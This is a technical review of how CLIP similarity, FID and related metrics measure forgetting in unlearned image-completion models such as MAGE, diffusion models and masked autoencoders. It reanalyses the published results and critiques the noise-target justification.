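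The type of image also matters. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, expect a narrower cone for medical images because they vary less than everyday photos. A forget set of a few similar classes should also have a narrower cone, so the figure of 0.47 cannot replace a measurement on the tester's own images.

Researchers disagree about whether cosine similarity between CLIP image embeddings is reliable, since CLIP's training compares images only with captions. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that using the image encoder alone is suboptimal, and reports better image retrieval after converting one of the two images' representations into the text modality. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) replies that an image's similarities to enough different captions determine its embedding,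 and therefore its similarity to every other image. In its retrieval test on photos of cats and dogs, CLIP reached an average precision of 87.1% when searching by image, compared with 81.8% and 84.3% for two versions of DINO, a model trained on images alone. CLIP did better when searching by text, reaching 99.3%. Because CLIP did no worse than DINO at image search, there is good reason to keep using CLIP similarity, although this result doesn't give the scale a natural zero.

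### Floor, ceiling and retain set

The floor is the similarity a picture gets when the hidden region holds no information about the photo. To measure it, the tester replaces that region of the real photo with something unrelated, such as random noise, a flat colour or the same region of another photo, and scores the result like any other output. These fillings are unlikely to give the same score. A grey or noisy square adds an obvious feature that the real photo lacks, so it may change the embedding a lot. A patch from another photo looks more natural but may introduce a new object. It makes sense to compute all three floors and choose the main one before scoring the unlearned model, because a tester who chooses afterwards can make the result look better or worse.

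The donor photo should come from a different class. If another golden retriever's head fills the hole in a golden retriever photo, the hidden region still holds information about the class.

Floor images also need the same processing as the reconstructions. With MAGE, for example, this means converting them into its tokens and back. Otherwise, their visible parts will be closer to the photo than those of any reconstruction, and the floor will be too high. An unlearned model can still score below the floor if it turns the visible region into noise as well and the tester doesn't paste the real pixels back, because its output then has less in common with the photo than a floor image does.

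The ceiling is the similarity between two runs of the original model with different seeds. For a masked autoencoder it is exactly 1. For MAGE or Palette it will usually be lower, which matters when the tester compares the original model's outputs with the unlearned model's. Suppose two runs of the original model have a similarity of 0.85 on the retain set. If the original and unlearned models also have a similarity of 0.85, the score does not indicate damage. The two models need different seeds for this comparison, because with matched seeds an unchanged model would score 1 against itself, and 0.85 would indicate a real change.

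When the reference is the real photo, the tester can also score the two runs against it and subtract one score from the other. The differences should average close to zero, and their spread shows how large a drop random sampling alone can produce.

The retain set shows whether the drop is specific to the forgotten images. If similarity falls by 0.10 on both sets, the model has probably become worse at completing images in general. The retain set needs its own floor because the same damage causes a smaller drop for classes that are easier to complete from their surroundings.

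### Scaling the drop

With a floor, the tester can express a drop as a share of the largest drop that was possible:

scaled score = (before − after) / (before − floor)

This formula is an illustration, not a published measure. It equals 0 if unlearning changed nothing and 1 if similarity fell to the floor.

For the diffusion model with the 8 × 8 hole, similarity on the forget set fell from 0.89 before unlearning to 0.69 after. The published averages are compatible with a floor of either 0.65 or 0.50, both hypothetical values. With a floor of 0.65, the scaled score would be 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.83, meaning the model would have lost most of the similarity it could lose. With a floor of 0.50, it would be 0.20 / 0.39 = 0.51.

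A small drop in similarity can also cover most of the distance to the floor. The masked autoencoder's similarity fell only from 0.71 to 0.67, but if the floor were 0.66, its scaled score would be 0.8. This would be close to the diffusion model's 0.83, even though the masked autoencoder's raw drop was only a fifth as large.

The scaled score becomes unstable when the original model scores close to the floor, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dividing the average drop by the average gap is therefore safer than computing a ratio for each image and averaging the ratios. Cosine similarity isn't proportional to the amount of information in a picture, so a scaled score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the content is gone.

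### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

Some photos are much easier to complete than others, whichever model does it. Subtracting the scores image by image removes most of this variation. For each image, the tester averages over the seeds and computes d = before − after. With N images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average drop is

mean(d) ± 1.96 · s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the individual drops. Suppose there are 500 images, both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the scores correlate at 0.8. The paired interval is then ±0.008. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the scores as two independent samples, it would be ±0.019.

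This formula assumes that images are independent, but images from the same class may not be, since unlearning can work well on golden retrievers and badly on goldfish. To get an interval that generalises beyond the classes tested, the tester can resample whole classes. They draw 100 classes at random from the 100 tested, allowing repeats, and compute the average drop. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The same method gives an interval for the scaled score if the tester recalculates the floor for each resample.

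Adding images reduces the variance of the average drop more than adding seeds per image does. With N images and S seeds per image, this variance is σ²_image / N + σ²_seed / (N · S), and increasing S shrinks only the second term.

None of this accounts for chance in the unlearning procedure. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, distinguish the seed used to train the original model from the seed used to unlearn it. With I training seeds and J unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average result is

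(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

More unlearning runs therefore can't compensate for having only one original model. In image classification, with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning runs for each, the training seed caused more of the variation than the unlearning run for most methods. For UNSIR, the standard deviation of forget-set accuracy was about 6 percentage points across training seeds and 5 across unlearning runs (variances of 38.6 and 22.9). Chance may also matter more in longer runs. When *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on a small language model with four seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow at first and widened as unlearning went on.

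Researchers are unlikely to train dozens of large image models for such a test, but whether that matters depends on the claim. An audit of one finished model needs no other training or unlearning seeds because its conclusions apply only to that model. A claim that a method works in general needs several training seeds and several unlearning seeds. Researchers with only one original model should at least repeat the unlearning with different seeds and limit their conclusions to that model.

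### Images that the average hides

Suppose an unlearned model scores 0.69 on all but ten of 5,000 forget images and still restores those ten at 0.95. The average is 0.6905, which rounds to 0.69, even though those ten images may be the only ones that matter for a privacy request.

Testers should publish the distribution of scores and show the highest-scoring forget images next to their photos. Common-looking pictures score higher against everything, so it helps to rank images by how far each exceeds its own floor as well as by raw score. Testers can also count the images that score above the 99th percentile of the floor scores. If the outputs scored like floor images, about 50 out of 5,000 would exceed that threshold by chance, so 60 would be unremarkable but 200 would need an explanation.

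For models that sample their output, both the average score and the best score across seeds matter, because a user can keep generating until the right picture appears. The best of 20 attempts will usually score higher than the best of five even if the model has retained nothing, so the original model and the floor need the same number of attempts.

Finding no reproduced images in a sample doesn't prove that the model can't reproduce any from the forget set. If the tester checks 5,000 images chosen at random from the forget set and the model reproduces none of them, the 95% upper limit on the share it can still reproduce is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A forget set of 100 ImageNet classes contains roughly 130,000 training images, so up to about 78 could still be reproducible at that limit.

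## What the published scores show

Li and colleagues introduced this use of CLIP similarity in 2024, and most later scores come from papers that copied their design. None of these papers reports a floor, so a single score means little. The change in score after unlearning is more informative, provided the reader checks the images from both before and after.

### How Li and colleagues made the models forget

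Their method trains a new encoder E, starting from the original encoder E₀, to minimise

‖E(T(x_r)) − E₀(T(x_r))‖ + α ‖E(T(x_f)) − E₀(T(n))‖

Here x_r is a retain image, x_f is a forget image, n is an image of Gaussian noise, and T hides the central square. The first term protects the retain images and the second pushes the forget images towards noise. The weight α is 0.25 in the main experiments, and each batch contains equal numbers of retain and forget images.

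In theory the noise should have the same covariance as the training images. The covariance matrix for 256×256 colour images would take about 144 GB of memory, so Li and colleagues used independent noise for every pixel value instead. The diffusion model's encoder also receives a noisy copy of the complete picture, so for forget images they give the original encoder pure noise instead. Researchers disagree about whether noise is the right target.

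No earlier method had dealt with image-to-image models, so the four baselines are adapted from other tasks. Max Loss increases the model's ordinary training loss on the forget images. Noisy Label trains the model to output noise for them, and Retain Label trains it to output retain images. Random Encoder pushes the encoder's output towards random numbers, not towards the embedding of a noise image. All four also train on retain images to limit the damage to their reconstruction.

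### Subtracting the retain drop

To separate forgetting from general damage, a tester can subtract the retain drop from the forget drop, which gives a simple net drop:

net drop = (forget before − forget after) − (retain before − retain after)

For the method of Li and colleagues, the published averages give these values:

| Model | Hole in patches | Forget set | Retain set | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
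| Diffusion | 8 × 8 | 0.89 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.19 |
| MAGE | 8 × 8 | 0.77 → 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Masked autoencoder | 8 × 8 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion | 4 × 4 | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.08 |
| MAGE | 4 × 4 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Masked autoencoder | 4 × 4 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.03 |

With the larger hole, the diffusion model and MAGE show a large drop on the forget set and almost none on the retain set. The masked autoencoder's result is much weaker, with a net drop (the forget-set drop minus the retain-set drop) of 0.03. Rounding could put each published score off by 0.005, and the net drop combines four scores, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. Li and colleagues describe the forget-set drops as significant for all three models and all metrics, which is generous for the masked autoencoder's change of 0.04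 in CLIP similarity. The masked autoencoder may still have forgotten as much as the other models. Its CLIP score may have started too low to fall much further, and its forget-set FID rose from 84.1 to 153.0 while its retain-set FID rose only from 56.7 to 59.9.

The net drop also changes how the baselines look. With the 8 × 8 hole:

| Method | Diffusion | MAGE | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
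| Proposed method | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Proposed method, substitute retain images | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Max Loss | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Noisy Label | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Retain Label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Random Encoder | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Max Loss lowered the diffusion model's forget score from 0.89 to 0.76, but it also lowered the retain score from 0.88 to 0.77. The model got worse at completing pictures in general, not just the ones it was meant to forget.

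On MAGE, however, Max Loss beat the proposed method. Its forget score was 0.55 against 0.60, its forget-set FID was 115.2 against 83.4, and its retain-set score was only 0.01 worse. Someone who needed unlearning only for MAGE would have good reason to pick it. Li and colleagues claim that no baseline works well on all three models, and their numbers support that for the diffusion model and MAGE. In the last column, all the values lie between 0.01 and 0.03, so rounding alone could produce the differences and CLIP similarity can't rank the methods.

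The row with substitute retain images covers the case where the real retain images are no longer available. Li and colleagues replaced them with images from classes in neither the forget set nor the retain set and found "only a slight performance drop". For the diffusion model, though, the net drop shrank by almost half, because the forget score fell less (to 0.74) and the retain score fell more (to 0.83) than with the real retain images.

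### Adjusting how much a model forgets

The method above produces one unlearned model for each choice of α. In *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization*, presented at ICLR 2025, Feng and colleagues produce a series of models instead, from thorough to mild forgetting. They work with two quantities:

f₁ = ‖h(T(x_f)) − h₀(T(n))‖

f₂ = ‖h(T(x_r)) − h₀(T(x_r))‖

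Here h₀ is the original model and h is the new one. Both f₁ and f₂ compare the models' complete outputs, not just the encoders' embeddings, and training can change the decoder too. The goal is to minimise f₂ while keeping f₁ ≤ ε. A small ε forces the output for forget images to be close to what the original model produces from noise, while a larger ε allows more recognisable images.

The first phase of training finds both ends of the range for ε by minimizing f₁ and then f₂. The second raises ε through that range in steps of 25%. Each update follows the gradient of f₂ and adds enough of the gradient of f₁ to make progress towards the constraint. Feng and colleagues prove that, for convex functions, the resulting models are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model improves one quantity without worsening the other. They acknowledge in their appendix that only a weaker guarantee holds for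 non-convex functions, which neural networks generally are.

They used the same two datasets and numbers of classes as Li and colleagues. These are the CLIP similarities to the real images, with the forget score first:

| Setting | Diffusion | MAGE | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Strictest | 0.55 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
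| ε raised by 25% | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| ε raised by 50% | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| ε raised by 75% | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| Loosest | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.84 |

The diffusion model's forget score rises steadily from 0.55 to 0.77 as the constraint loosens, as intended. The masked autoencoder's forget score also rises, from 0.69 to 0.82, but its retain score rises by almost as much. Its net drop is only 0.06 at the strictest setting and 0.02 at the loosest, so ε mostly controls how much both sets are damaged. MAGE hardly responds to ε, with a net drop of 0.29 at both the strictest and loosest settings.

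Feng and colleagues also reran the method of Li and colleagues under the name "Composite Loss", and the retain score fell much further than in the original paper. It fell by 0.16 for the masked autoencoder, 0.08 for MAGE and 0.11 for the diffusion model, compared with 0.01 for each in the original. The two versions may not be the same method, because Feng and colleagues describe Composite Loss as Noisy Label plus a weighted loss on the retain set, which doesn't match the encoder loss above.

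The baselines vary even more. Both papers unlearned MAGE on 100 ImageNet classes, probably with holes of the same size, yet the forget scores after unlearning were:

| Baseline on MAGE | In Li and colleagues | In Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Max Loss | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Retain Label | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Max Loss was the strongest method in one paper and nearly useless in the other, and the reverse was true of Retain Label. Two swapped rows in one of the papers could explain this reversal. A swap would not reconcile the diffusion model results, though, where Retain Label scored 0.69 in one paper and 0.87 in the other. Different training settings may also have caused the discrepancies. Whatever the cause, a baseline's poor score in one paper is weak evidence that the method is poor.

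### Why a fixed threshold fails

The published scores rule out a fixed cut-off, such as 0.75, below which any image counts as forgotten, because a model that has forgotten nothing can get the same score as one that has undergone unlearning. In the results of Li and colleagues, the untouched diffusion model scores 0.88 on the retain set with the 8 × 8 hole, and the unlearned model also scores 0.88 on the forget set with the 4 × 4 hole.

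Changing the reconstruction model causes the same problem. The original masked autoencoder scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the two sets with the larger hole, so a cut-off of 0.75 would count it as having forgotten both before any unlearning. The unlearned MAGE would fail with the smaller hole, at 0.79. Raising the cut-off to 0.80 would let it pass, but the original MAGE would also pass with the larger hole, at 0.77.

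For the same original masked autoencoder and dataset, one paper reports a score of 0.88 and the other reports 0.71 to 0.73. A cut-off calibrated on one group's pipeline may therefore not suit another's.

Comparing the forget score with the retain score after unlearning avoids the need for a universal cut-off, but it can mislead because the two scores may differ even before unlearning. The original MAGE that Feng and colleagues tested scored 0.78 on the forget set and 0.85 on the retain set. A reader who saw only those two numbers might mistake the gap of 0.07 for mild forgetting, when it only reflects how the classes were divided between the sets.

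### When CLIP similarity and FID disagree

For the masked autoencoder with the 8 × 8 hole, Li and colleagues report the following forget-set scores:

| Method | CLIP similarity (lower = more forgetting) | FID (higher = more forgetting) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 84.1 |
| Max Loss | 0.65 | 112.6 |
| Proposed method | 0.67 | 153.0 |

CLIP similarity shows slightly more forgetting with Max Loss, while FID shows much more with the proposed method. The inception score also shows more forgetting with the proposed method, at 11.0 compared with 15.2 for Max Loss. The disagreement between CLIP similarity and FID is starker for the smaller hole, where CLIP similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.83 with both methods, but FID rose from 15.8 to 20.2 with Max Loss and to 45.1 with the proposed method.

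These results are consistent because only CLIP similarity compares images individually. A model that fills every hole with the same kind of noise shifts all the images in the same direction, which produces a high FID. If a model instead replaced each goldfish with a convincing frog and each frog with a convincing goldfish, the pairwise similarities would fall but FID would stay low. Max Loss may have caused a similar swap in the masked autoencoder, but confirming this would require inspecting the images.

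In Varshney and Torra's tests on images with the planted "+++" mark, using MAGE with the 8 × 8 hole, Max Loss and a baseline that trains the model to output noise both had a CLIP similarity of 0.64 on the forget set. But Max Loss had an FID of 109.9, while the noise baseline had 48.8. FID here is measured against the outputs of the model before unlearning.

FID and CLIP similarity also disagree on the retain set. As Feng and colleagues loosened the constraint on the diffusion model, its retain-set FID fell to 53.0, compared with 81.5 for the original model. By that measure, unlearning improved the retained pictures. But their CLIP similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.84, a loss that FID alone would not show. Further training on the retained classes may have made the output look more typical of them, even as the model restored individual photos less accurately.

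Small test sets inflate FID because it relies on an estimated covariance matrix, commonly for 2,048 features, and errors in that estimate add to the distance. For MAGE at the default setting, Li and colleagues report a retain-set FID of 15.0 on the 5,000 images in their main results and 92.7 on the 500 images in their ablation study. Neither the FIDs nor the CLIP scores (0.74 and 0.65) are comparable between the two evaluations.

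If CLIP similarity and FID rank methods differently, the choice between them should depend on what the test is for. CLIP similarity suits questions about particular photos, while FID is better at detecting that the outputs as a group no longer look like photos. Averaging the two into one ranking would hide why they differ, which is often clear from looking at a few dozen reconstructions.

### Scores that stop moving

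CLIP similarity can also stop responding while the pictures continue to change. Li and colleagues varied the weight α on the forgetting term and scored each resulting model on the smaller test set. These are forget-set scores:

| Weight α | MAGE, CLIP | MAGE, FID | Masked autoencoder, CLIP | Masked autoencoder, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 101.2 | 0.79 | 179.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 169.4 | 0.78 | 198.6 |
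| 0.1 | 0.54 | 179.5 | 0.78 | 205.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 183.4 | 0.78 | 213.0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 184.6 | 0.78 | 213.0 |

For MAGE, CLIP similarity reaches 0.54 at α = 0.1 and stays there, while FID rises by another five points. With 500 images and one run per setting, a rise that small could be due to chance. The difference is clearer for the masked autoencoder, whose similarity stays at 0.78 from α = 0.05 onwards while FID rises from 198.6 to 213.0 before also levelling off.

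In Feng and colleagues' results, the effect is much stronger for MAGE. From the strictest to the loosest setting of ε, FID on the forget set falls from 139 to 109 and the inception score rises from 13.2 to 15.8, both signs of more realistic pictures, but CLIP similarity rises only from 0.46 to 0.48. Three of the baselines have similar CLIP scores, 0.47 to 0.49, and FIDs of 94 to 106. A user who chose ε by CLIP similarity would see almost no difference in forgetting between the settings and would pick the loosest, because it harms performance on the retain set least.

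The most likely explanation is that these scores are near the floor. Once the hole contains nothing useful, making it noisier or a little more photo-like can't lower the similarity much further. This remains a guess without a measured floor. A flat score doesn't prove that two models have forgotten equally, because the measure has little range left near the floor.

Nor is the MAGE score always so stable. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues gradually replaced the real retain images with images from other classes:

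| Real retain images | Forget-set CLIP similarity | Forget-set FID |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.46 | 139.2 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 138.5 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 140.4 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 141.7 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 144.4 |
| 0% | 0.62 | 147.2 |

They conclude that losing real retain images has little effect on their method. The FID scores support that, but CLIP similarity jumps by 0.15 between the 80% and 60% rows, more than seven times its change across the whole range of ε. The jump persists over four rows, so a single misprint can't explain it. The models may have changed in a way that FID doesn't detect, or the evaluation may have differed between rows. Repeating the runs with several seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

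### The same protocol with the opposite reading

Varshney and Torra keep the classes, the central holes and the three metrics, but they treat a high CLIP similarity on the forget set as a good sign. They reason that an unlearned model should still complete a picture sensibly, and that a high score shows the output isn't just noise. Their method first increases the loss on the forget images and then fine-tunes the model on the retain images.

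In the test with the diffusion model, the planted mark and the 8 × 8 hole, their method had a forget score of 0.945 and the method of Li and colleagues had a score of 0.498. By each paper's standard, its own result would be a success and the other's a failure. The FID between their model's outputs and those of a model never trained on the mark was low, at 14.0. This supports their reading in this case because it suggests that the model lost the mark but kept its general ability, which CLIP similarity alone couldn't have shown.

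They also reran the earlier method on MAGE without the mark. With the 4 × 4 hole, they got 0.79 on the forget set and 0.84 on the retain set, the same scores Li and colleagues reported. With the 8 × 8 hole, the printed scores are 0.74 and 0.60, where the earlier paper has 0.60 and 0.74. The two scores must be in the wrong columns, since the FIDs of 82.9 and 14.9 almost match the earlier 83.4 and 15.0. This is the closest replication of any published score of this kind.

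The method of Varshney and Torra scores 0.77 on the forget set once the columns are swapped back. Li and colleagues report the same score for MAGE before unlearning, so by their standard the method produced no forgetting. Some other entries are probably misprints. For example, one retain score for the diffusion model is 0.18 alongside an FID of 18.1, but images that resemble their reference set that closely should score far higher.

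Varshney and Torra's most useful addition is a test on 50 classes that were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The diffusion model scored 0.74 on these classes after unlearning with Li and colleagues' method and 0.89 with Varshney and Torra's. The FIDs, measured against the original model's outputs, were 79.1 and 12.7 respectively. On the retain set, both methods had scored 0.88 in the experiment with the planted mark. Li and colleagues' method thus seems to protect the retained classes it trains on but damage others. Testing on the retain set won't reveal this damage, so testers should also use images from classes that the unlearning run never used.

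Some newer work still uses a forget set and a retain set but measures forgetting differently. *ForgetMe* (2025), a benchmark for removing selected content from images, uses the cosine distance between the CLIP embeddings of original and inpainted images. It also uses CLIP as a classifier to check whether the altered image still shows the original class, which can distinguish an image that lost its subject from one that only looks different.

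*Divergence Decoding* (2026) tests a model that generates images from class labels, so there is no masked photo to restore and no natural reference image. The experiment randomly splits ImageNet's dog classes evenly between a forget set and a retain set. This tests precision harder than a retain set of unrelated classes would, since the model must lose some breeds and keep similar ones. Forgetting is measured with VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to assess whether an image shows the named subject. With modest unlearning, the average score for the forgotten breeds fell from 97% to 20%. A model that produced only noise would also score low, so a second model compared image quality before and after unlearning. Quality barely changed for the retained breeds and fell for the forgotten ones.

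## What a model that has forgotten should produce

Researchers read the forget-set score in opposite ways because they disagree about what the model should put in the hole. Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues want something close to noise, while Varshney and Torra want a plausible picture that no longer depends on the removed photo. A tester can't tell whether 0.60 is a better score than 0.77 without knowing which output is right.

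### The argument for noise

Li and colleagues base their choice on the claim that Gaussian noise is the furthest target from the forget images. In formal terms, let P be the distribution of the forget images, with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let Q be any output distribution with the same mean and covariance. Lemma 1 states that

D(P ‖ Q) ≤ D(P ‖ N(0, Σ))

where D is the KL divergence and N(0, Σ) is a Gaussian.

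The inequality is false, and one dimension is enough to show it. Let P be uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. Let Q be concentrated near ±1, with half its probability spread evenly between about 0.898 and 1.098 and the other half on the mirror-image interval. Q also has mean 0 and variance 1. But Q never produces values near 0, which P often does, so D(P ‖ Q) is infinite. The divergence from P to the Gaussian is only

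½ ln(2πe) − ln(2√3) ≈ 1.42 − 1.24 = 0.18

The counterexample still works when the divergence is finite. If we draw from Q 99% of the time and from P the other 1%, the mixture still has mean 0 and variance 1, and its divergence is about 3.8, more than 20 times the Gaussian's. Li and colleagues may have had in mind a related textbook theorem, that the Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance. But that theorem is about how spread out Q is, not how far Q is from P.

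Feng and colleagues repeat the lemma and conclude that moving away from the forget images means moving towards Gaussian noise, but the same counterexample rules that out.

Li and colleagues also argue that if the outputs share the mean and covariance of the forget images, privacy improves because it becomes statistically hard to decide whether an output belongs to the forget set. But their noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photo are usually alike. Even noise with the right covariance wouldn't look like a photo, so anyone could tell the two apart.

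Their experimental evidence is also weak. They compared Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −1 and 1, using 500 images per set, and found that Gaussian noise generally lowered the forget-set similarity more. Uniform noise on that range has a variance of 1/3, compared with 1 for the Gaussian, so the test changed the strength of the noise as well as its shape. They also assumed that a lower similarity is better, which is the point in dispute.

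Feng and colleagues offer a more practical defence in an appendix. They consider an alternative in which the developer masks the private region, fills it in from the background, and trains the model to reproduce the result. The filled-in picture must not contain the information to be forgotten, though they think an extra discriminator could ensure this. Their main objection is that such training only confuses what the model has learned, which they call "a superficial form of unlearning". In their experience, noise may have a more pronounced effect.

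They report no experiment comparing the two, and noise can be just as superficial. *RUB* (2025) attacked image-completion models that output grey or noisy patches for forget images and recovered content the models should have forgotten.

Noise suits some purposes, such as stopping a model from completing pornographic images, where a plausible completion would be a failure. But Feng and colleagues also define approximate unlearning as producing a model that performs much like a retrained one, and there is no reason to expect a retrained model to output noise.

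### The argument for a plausible picture

Varshney and Torra note that a good model can handle images it wasn't trained on. A model retrained on the remaining photos would still continue lines, colours and textures into the hole. They conclude that an unlearned model should treat forget images as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike its training data.

This differs slightly from behaving like a retrained model. If a developer removes one photo of a golden retriever and keeps hundreds of others, the removed photo will still be in distribution for the retrained model. Varshney and Torra accept that similar retain images can bring a forget image back into distribution, but argue that their formal guarantee still holds.

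Their method has two stages. The first is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters θ in steps of size η to increase the loss L on the forget images:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇L(θₜ)

Gradient ascent stops after T steps, or earlier if the model has moved further than a threshold λ from the original. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the retain images. In a test on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent moved the outputs away from those of a retrained model, and fine-tuning brought them back.

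The guarantee assumes a convex loss whose gradient has a size between g and G. Varshney and Torra state that the forget images become out-of-distribution when λ ≤ ηTg², and that the method provides (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = 0 and δ = η(T + 1)G². In the usual definition, the probabilities of any outcome under unlearning and under retraining differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ. With ε = 0, a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing. δ grows with every step and is always larger than λ, so the guarantee weakens as the method pushes the forget images further away. The derivation also bounds only the rise in the loss and doesn't compare the result with a retrained model. Support for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

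### The planted mark and the retrained autoencoder

Varshney and Torra added a "+++" mark to the forget images. A model retrained on only the unmarked retain images would not be trained to draw the mark, so a model that has forgotten should produce images without it.

CIFAR-10 is small enough to allow retraining. They made an autoencoder forget one of the ten classes and computed the FID between its outputs and those of a retrained model, so lower values are better:

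| Method | Forget set, marked | Retain set, marked | Forget set, unmarked | Retain set, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent only | 237.7 | 210.1 | 209.3 | 175.7 |
| Merged objective | 202.1 | 127.7 | 191.2 | 98.7 |
| Earlier method with noise target | 123.6 | 74.2 | 103.3 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46.9 | 3.8 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Ascent, then fine-tuning | 16.2 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 4.8 |

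The gap between 16.2 and 123.6 is good evidence that training towards noise produces a model far from the one retraining would produce. In the unmarked results, fine-tuning alone, presumably on the retain images, scored 12.6 on the forget set, almost the same as the full method's 12.1, and did slightly better on the retain set. Gradient ascent helped only when there was something as specific as the mark to remove. For an ordinary class, the fine-tuned model was already close to the retrained one.

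The other numbers from CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence. In the marked test, every method had an inception score between 1.05 and 1.13, close to the lowest possible score of 1, though Varshney and Torra take their scores as a sign of crisp images. When they removed 20% or 75% of the images in two classes, the FID on the forget set was about 110 for every method, including gradient ascent alone. Most of that FID must come from a difference common to all the outputs, so we can't use it to tell which method removed the samples best. The methods differed only on the retain set, where Varshney and Torra's method had an FID of 9.7 at 75% removal and the others had 13.7 to 15.0.

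Varshney and Torra don't report how many reconstructions still contained the mark, so their evidence that it disappeared is mostly example pictures. A count would have been easy to make and more convincing.

Retraining MAGE wasn't feasible, so the paper instead treated a high forget-set FID against the marked model as evidence of forgetting. With the 8 × 8 hole, its method scored 27.4, the second lowest of the five methods, while the earlier noise-based method scored 53.6. The low score doesn't mean that the paper's method failed. This FID is a poor way to detect the mark because a small mark affects few pixels, so removing it may barely change the FID, while noise changes it a lot.

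A planted mark is also an imperfect substitute for memorised content. The large models learned it in a late round of fine-tuning, so it may be easier to remove than a detail from the original training. A removed mark may also come back. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in an image classifier and then edited one layer to remove it. The trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger was still present in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten training steps.

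### What the high CLIP scores are worth

In the marked test on MAGE with the 8 × 8 hole, the forget-set similarity was 0.731 for Varshney and Torra's method and 0.61 for Li and colleagues' method. Varshney and Torra name a reference for FID in each experiment but never name one for CLIP similarity.

With a planted mark, the score could have opposite meanings depending on the reference image, which isn't specified. A model that redraws the plus signs scores higher if the reference is the marked photo and lower if it is the clean one. The reference is probably a real photo, because the unmarked tests closely reproduced the scores that Li and colleagues had measured against real photos. But that doesn't show whether the reference photos in the marked test had the mark.

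The Random Encoder baseline also scored high, at 0.72 in the same test. For the diffusion model with the mark and the 4 × 4 hole, Random Encoder scored 0.93 and their method 0.88, so the baseline would be the better method if higher is better. Their method's score rose to 0.945 with the 8 × 8 hole, which is odd because a larger hole should be harder to fill.

They also had MAGE extend images outwards. In the two settings, their method scored 0.78 and 0.63 on the forget set and the noise-based method scored 0.69 and 0.51, but Random Encoder again tied with theirs. With MAGE and the 8 × 8 hole, every method scored 0.87 or 0.88 on classes outside both sets, so CLIP similarity hardly differed between methods even though their FIDs ranged from 12.4 to 36.7.

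In the unmarked test, the diffusion model scored 0.97 on the forget set with the 4 × 4 hole and 0.89 with the 8 × 8 hole after unlearning. Li and colleagues had measured 0.96 and 0.89 for a diffusion model before any unlearning. The method may have left the model almost unchanged, or a retrained model might score the same, in which case the result is ideal. A retrained model's CLIP similarity would help to decide between these explanations, but Varshney and Torra don't report one, even for CIFAR-10. They describe the plausible but inaccurate fillings of large holes as what a retrained model would produce, but this is still a prediction.

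### Matching the retrained model

If retraining is the standard, a good score is neither high nor low but equal to the retrained model's. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) states the principle for classifiers: the unlearned model should treat forgotten samples as unseen test data, and the closer its accuracy is to the retrained model's, the better. For CLIP similarity, the quantity to report on the forget set is

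gap = similarity of unlearned model − similarity of retrained model

A positive gap suggests that the unlearned model still restores the photos better than it should. A negative gap indicates over-forgetting, where the model does worse than one that never had the photos. In a made-up example, the original model scores 0.77 and the retrained model scores 0.75. An unlearned model that scores 0.75 meets the target, while one that scores 0.60 misses it by 0.15. Ranking models by lowest score would wrongly put the second one first.

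One retrained model isn't enough for comparison, because its score depends partly on the random seed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend training a few models without the forget data and checking whether the unlearned model's score falls within their range. "Zero is the wrong target", they write, since even a retrained classifier can partly recognise a class it never trained on if that class resembles others. They take a score far above the range as a sign that the method hid the data, and a score far below it as a sign that the method erased more than retraining would. Their scores come from the internal layers of classifiers, but the same comparison works for CLIP similarity.

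An average can hide high scores on individual photos, so for each photo the tester should also subtract the retrained models' average score from the unlearned model's score, and look at the largest positive gaps. Even a match on every photo wouldn't prove deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any model, one can build another with identical outputs whose hidden layer still contains everything the original model had learned.

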